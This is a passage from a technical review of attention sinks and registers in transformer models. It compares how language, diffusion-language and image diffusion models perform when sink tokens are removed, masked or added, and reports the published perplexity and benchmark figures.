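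Extra computation can't explain the results on starting block and number of registers. Regularization, meaning anything that steers training towards better-behaved features, is harder to rule out. Starodubcev and colleagues suggest that registers may act as regularizers, but say they can't fully explain why registers help.

One of their experiments supports the suggestion. They trained the base pixel model with an added objective that aligns its internal features with those of a pretrained vision encoder. At epoch 600, registers lowered FID from 4.80 to 3.80 without this objective, but only from 3.56 to 3.38 with it. Most of the benefit disappeared once the network had another source of well-organized features. The objective could well reduce the need for a place to build up global information. It is hard to see why it would remove a need for somewhere to put excess attention or hold a large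 norm, since it leaves softmax and normalization unchanged.

Registers had mixed results on video. Zhou, Geng and Guo (2026), in *JVT*, trained a similar pixel-based model on short clips of human actions. With the default sampling method, the video version of FID was 136.5 without registers and 137.9 with them. With twice as many sampling steps, registers improved the score from 145.2 to 135.1.

The clearest gain came from register guidance, a method by Starodubcev and colleagues that compares the network's predictions with registers, $v_r$, and without them, $v_{nr}$, and exaggerates the difference:

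$$v=v_{nr}+w\,(v_r-v_{nr}),\qquad w>1$$

This lowered the score to 129.2, but the network had never trained without its registers, so the method may work partly by steering away from a damaged prediction. It brought no clear gain on three datasets of faces, skies and tai chi. The patches also attended less to the registers in those models, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that registers contribute less when the videos are all alike.

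## Whether trained models still work when their sinks are removed

Removing a sink from a trained model tests only whether that particular model depends on it, which is the weakest form of necessity. Language models that generate text from left to right usually perform much worse without their sinks, while diffusion models for language and images mostly still work. The causal mask is the most obvious explanation, but differences in how strong the sinks were and how researchers removed them could also contribute.

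### Dropping the first tokens

Llama 2 stopped working properly when Xiao and colleagues dropped the first few tokens from memory, but performance fell much less in some other models. The table shows perplexity by the number of initial tokens kept in memory alongside the most recent ones.

| Model | None | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
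| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |

All four models use causal attention, so the mask alone can't explain why perplexity rises by half in Falcon and 350-fold in Llama 2.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure to the softmax denominator. Most of it comes from the sink, so deleting the sink scales up all the other weights. Rizwan and colleagues report that one layer of a 15-billion-parameter model gives the first token 83% of its attention. Without that token, the other weights there would grow about sixfold, and in a head that gives it 99%, they would grow a hundredfold. A head that was doing almost nothing then adds a large mixture of whatever is left in memory, and this happens in many layers at once.

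A head can be nearly useless even though its sink is essential. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) deleted the heads that attended most to the beginning-of-sequence marker but left the marker in place. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B. Deleting these heads did little harm because they added almost nothing while attending to the marker, whereas a head that stays in the model after losing its sink adds noise.

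Sok and colleagues see these heads as redundant, which would make them a kind of spare capacity. That seems right for only some of them. At a ratio of 25%, accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 67.3% to 63.1% and perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so at least some of the heads must do something useful when they switch on.

Some tokens that look like sinks are not essential. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) tested a model that answers questions about video by switching off the vector coordinates that characterize sinks. Performance collapsed when they were switched off at the language model's own sink token, but changed little when they were switched off at all the other tokens that a criterion for vision-language models labels as sinks.

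### Dependence that comes from training

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters that differed in whether the marker always came first. They then ran each model with and without the marker.

| Training | Input at run time | Heads with a sink at the first token (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker not fixed in first place | Marker and text | 65.10 | 2.69 |
| Marker not fixed in first place | Text only | 65.15 | 2.70 |
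| Marker always first | Marker and text | 90.84 | 2.69 |
| Marker always first | Text only | 0.05 | 7.56 |

A loss of 2.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 15, and 7.56 to about 1,900. The two models predict text equally well when intact, so the task did not require the second model to depend so heavily on its marker. Peng and colleagues got a similar result with larger models. After their longer training run, models trained with a marker averaged 58.1% on six tests, and models trained without one averaged 58.2%.

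The first model still has a sink, though, because it uses whichever token comes first. Large models can do the same. Kiya and colleagues found a first-token sink in 93.2% of heads in Llama 2 7B with the marker and 93.1% without it, so deleting the marker is a poor way to remove the sink from Llama 2.

A dedicated sink can make a model more fragile. Xiao and colleagues trained two 160-million-parameter models, one of them with a learned sink token at the start of every text. With only recent text in memory, the ordinary model had a perplexity of 27.87 and the model trained with the sink token had a perplexity of 1,235. Keeping the first four tokens as well lowered the ordinary model's perplexity to 18.05, and keeping the sink token lowered the other model's to 18.01.

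The size of the collapse in performance when a sink is removed therefore indicates how consistently the model relied on that position during training. It is not evidence that every good model needs a sink. Models with gated attention, for example, work well while giving the first token less than 5% of their attention.

### Sinks that move

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of mask tokens and replace them with words over many steps. Their attention is bidirectional, so any position can serve as a sink for all the others. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues, 2025) studied three of these models: LLaDA-8B, trained from scratch; MMaDA-8B, a multimodal model built from LLaDA; and Dream-7B, which started from the weights of an autoregressive model.

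In LLaDA, sinks tended to move right as the model completed successive blocks of text. In Dream, they often started at the rightmost mask and moved left. Some lasted a single step. MMaDA's sinks mostly stayed in place, and many of its layers had no clear sink.

White space made up 36.8% of the sinks in LLaDA and mask tokens 36.6%. The share of white space is surprising because little of a text consists of it. The share of masks is less surprising, since about half of the generated positions are still masked on average over the whole process. Masks also bear on the spare-capacity explanation, because they have no content but the training loss includes the prediction at each of them. The network is therefore using positions as sinks that it also needs for prediction. A position can do both because serving as a sink mainly requires a small value vector.

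Rulli and colleagues then masked the strongest sinks in each head and layer during generation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school maths problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks).

| Model | Test | No sinks masked | 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B | GSM8K | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| LLaDA-8B | GSM8K | 76 | 75 | 73 | 55 |
| MMaDA-8B | GSM8K | 54 | 53 | 54 | 37 |
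| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 85 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Dream-7B | HumanEval | 60 | 64 | 61 | 57 |
| LLaDA-8B | HumanEval | 37 | 37 | 39 | 35 |
| MMaDA-8B | HumanEval | 16 | 16 | 18 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HumanEval | 66 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large gap between the two kinds of model may partly reflect how the researchers chose which positions to mask. For the diffusion models, they chose positions by the attention they received from the whole sequence at the previous step, so the mask missed any sink that had moved since then. For Llama, they chose the positions that the last token attended to most. In a head that reads content, those could include the word the head needs, so the mask may have removed more than sinks. Using the average attention from all tokens in both cases would be fairer, but I doubt it would close a gap this large, given how badly Llama 2 did in the earlier tests.

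In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much the sinks move during generation. They computed the average position of the sinks at each step, weighted by the attention each sink received, and then the variance of this average over the whole generation. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

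The measure exaggerates movement when there are several sinks. Suppose there are two, at positions 10 and 200. If the first gets three quarters of their combined attention at one step and a quarter at the next, the average position jumps from 57.5 to 152.5 although neither sink has moved. Rulli and colleagues' maps of individual heads are better evidence that sinks move.

Myrzakhan and colleagues conclude that unstable sinks can be pruned, but they removed weights, and the sinks were still present when the pruned model ran. A standard pruning method called Wanda ranks each weight by its size multiplied by the size of the activations it acts on, and they reduced the influence of sink positions on the activation sizes. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, their version averaged 53.2 on eight tests, against 52.7 for ordinary Wanda. With another standard method, SparseGPT, the scores were nearly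 equal. These small gains suggest that sinks are a poor guide to which weights matter.

### A sink token for diffusion language models

Although masking sinks does little harm, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *One Token Is Enough* that a better sink can noticeably improve a model. They trained diffusion language models with one extra token that every position could attend to but that could attend only to itself. A causal mask isolates the first token of a text in the same way. Because the extra token attends only to itself, it cannot collect information about the input.

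They compared it with gated attention and with an unmodified model. These are averages over the eight tests they used, in percent.

| Model | Training tokens | Unmodified | Sink token | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 30 billion | 40.6 | 45.8 | 42.9 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, from Qwen2.5 | 100 billion | 53.9 | 55.4 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, from scratch | 100 billion | 34.4 | 39.9 | 37.7 |

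The gain is much larger than in Gu and colleagues' small causal models, where a sink token lowered the loss by only 0.01. Unlike a causal model, which already has a position that is easy to find and always visible, a diffusion model has to find a new one as the masks disappear.

The two Qwen rows are harder to interpret. Qwen2.5 is an autoregressive model, so the extra token may partly help it adapt to bidirectional attention. The improvement also shrinks from 5.1 points to 1.5 in the larger model, but that model trained for longer, so the effects of size and training length can't be separated. The model trained from scratch didn't have to adapt from autoregressive attention, and it gained just as much as the small Qwen model.

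Further tests on the small Qwen model indicate that the sink token only absorbs attention. On five of the benchmarks, the average score was 38.7 without a sink token, 46.8 with one, 46.5 with two and 46.2 with four. Putting the token at the end of the sequence gave 46.6. Fixing its value vector at zero in every layer gave 46.9, so the token did not need to contribute to the heads' output. Pixel-based image models, by contrast, did better with 32 registers than with four, which is one reason to think those registers do something else.

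The sinks in existing diffusion language models are less extreme. Zhang and colleagues measured an average value vector of length 2.36 at LLaDA's sinks and 7.60 at ordinary tokens, and found a similar gap in Dream. A head that gives such a sink all its attention would still add about a third of the usual amount.

Adding positions to a trained model doesn't automatically help. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) appended unneeded mask tokens to LLaDA's input without retraining the model. Scores fell by up to 23 points in the base model and 27 in the instruction-tuned one, compared with 3 and 10 when a string of full stops was appended instead. The paper attributes the drop to the masks drawing attention away from relevant text. A new position apparently becomes useful as a sink only after the network has learned to use it.

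Together, the masking and training results illustrate why a sink may be useful even if a trained model still works without it. Masking LLaDA's strongest sink lowers its GSM8K score by one point, probably because each head can use another position instead. This doesn't show how well the model would have learned with no sinks, or with a better one from the start. A sink might also help mainly by making training faster or steadier, in which case removing it after training would do no harm.

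### Suppressing sinks in Stable Diffusion 3

Wu and Summa state that they tested only the trained model. They generated images for 553 prompts with Stable Diffusion 3, which processes text and image patches in one sequence. At each denoising step, they found the position that received the most attention in each head and set its attention weight to zero. Each altered image started from the same random noise as its unaltered counterpart.

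CLIP-T measures how well an image matches its prompt, and HPS-v2 predicts which images people would prefer.

| Suppressed in each head | Change in CLIP-T | Change in HPS-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top position, layer 12 | −0.0005 | +0.0003 |
| Top position, layers 6, 12 and 18 | +0.0009 | +0.0001 |
| Top five positions, layer 12 | +0.0011 | −0.0020 |

Wu and Summa had decided to treat changes in CLIP-T of up to 0.002 as negligible, and all three results are within that limit. The small drop in predicted preference with five positions removed was statistically significant. In a separate test on 64 prompts, masking 50 top positions lowered HPS-v2 by 0.020 more than masking 50 random ones.

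Masking the top position in all the heads of layer 12 at once changed the images themselves a good deal. On the same 64 prompts, the LPIPS score, which measures visual difference from the original, was 0.347 for the top position and 0.053 for a random one. The altered images often had a new layout or viewpoint but still showed what the prompt asked for.

Part of that sixfold difference arises because the top position receives far more attention than a random one. The top position received about 9.5% of the attention in layer 12. The sequence has more than 4,000 positions, so a random one receives about 0.02% on average. A better control would remove an equal amount of attention, spread over many random positions.

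The model's performance may hold up so well because the deleted position received only 9.5% of the attention. Deleting it multiplies the remaining weights by only about 1.1 on average, compared with about 6 in the language-model layer that gives its first token 83%. The intervention also covered at most three layers.

It is unclear whether these positions are sinks in the usual sense. All but one of the 48,000 recorded cases were text positions, but Wu and Summa did not identify the tokens, which could be padding, formatting or words from the prompt. If many are words, they are not low-information positions, and the result might show only that the model can still use a prompt when it has less access to one word. Wu and Summa acknowledge that their ranking method also favours text, because most of the attending positions are image patches.

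Wu and Summa also set value vectors to zero and saw no loss of alignment, but they seem to have tested the first position in the sequence, which was almost never the top recipient.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

Rulli and colleagues offer two reasons why diffusion language models tolerate the loss of a sink. First, the models' attention is bidirectional, so they can use other positions throughout the sequence, whereas all later tokens in a causal model rely on one fixed position. Second, diffusion models fill in only the words they are most confident about at each step, so if masking a sink makes some predictions uncertain, they can leave those words for later. An autoregressive model has to choose its next word immediately, and one wrong word can make the rest of a calculation wrong.

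Both reasons are plausible, but bidirectional attention doesn't guarantee robustness. Burtsev and colleagues' translation model had its memory tokens in an encoder with bidirectional attention, and it still failed without them. Sink movement isn't what protects diffusion models either, since MMaDA's sinks mostly stay in place and it also still works after losing one. Falcon uses causal attention, yet its perplexity rose by only half.

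In all the badly damaged models, many heads may have learned to use a position that was always available during training. A causal mask makes this likely by giving every text an obvious first position. A dedicated token could have the same effect in a bidirectional model.

Zhang and colleagues' models would be ideal for testing this, since they are bidirectional but have a fixed sink. If removing the added token made them collapse as Llama does, the cause would be reliance on one fixed position, and the causal mask would matter only because it encourages that reliance. If they lost little performance, bidirectional attention would explain more of the robustness.
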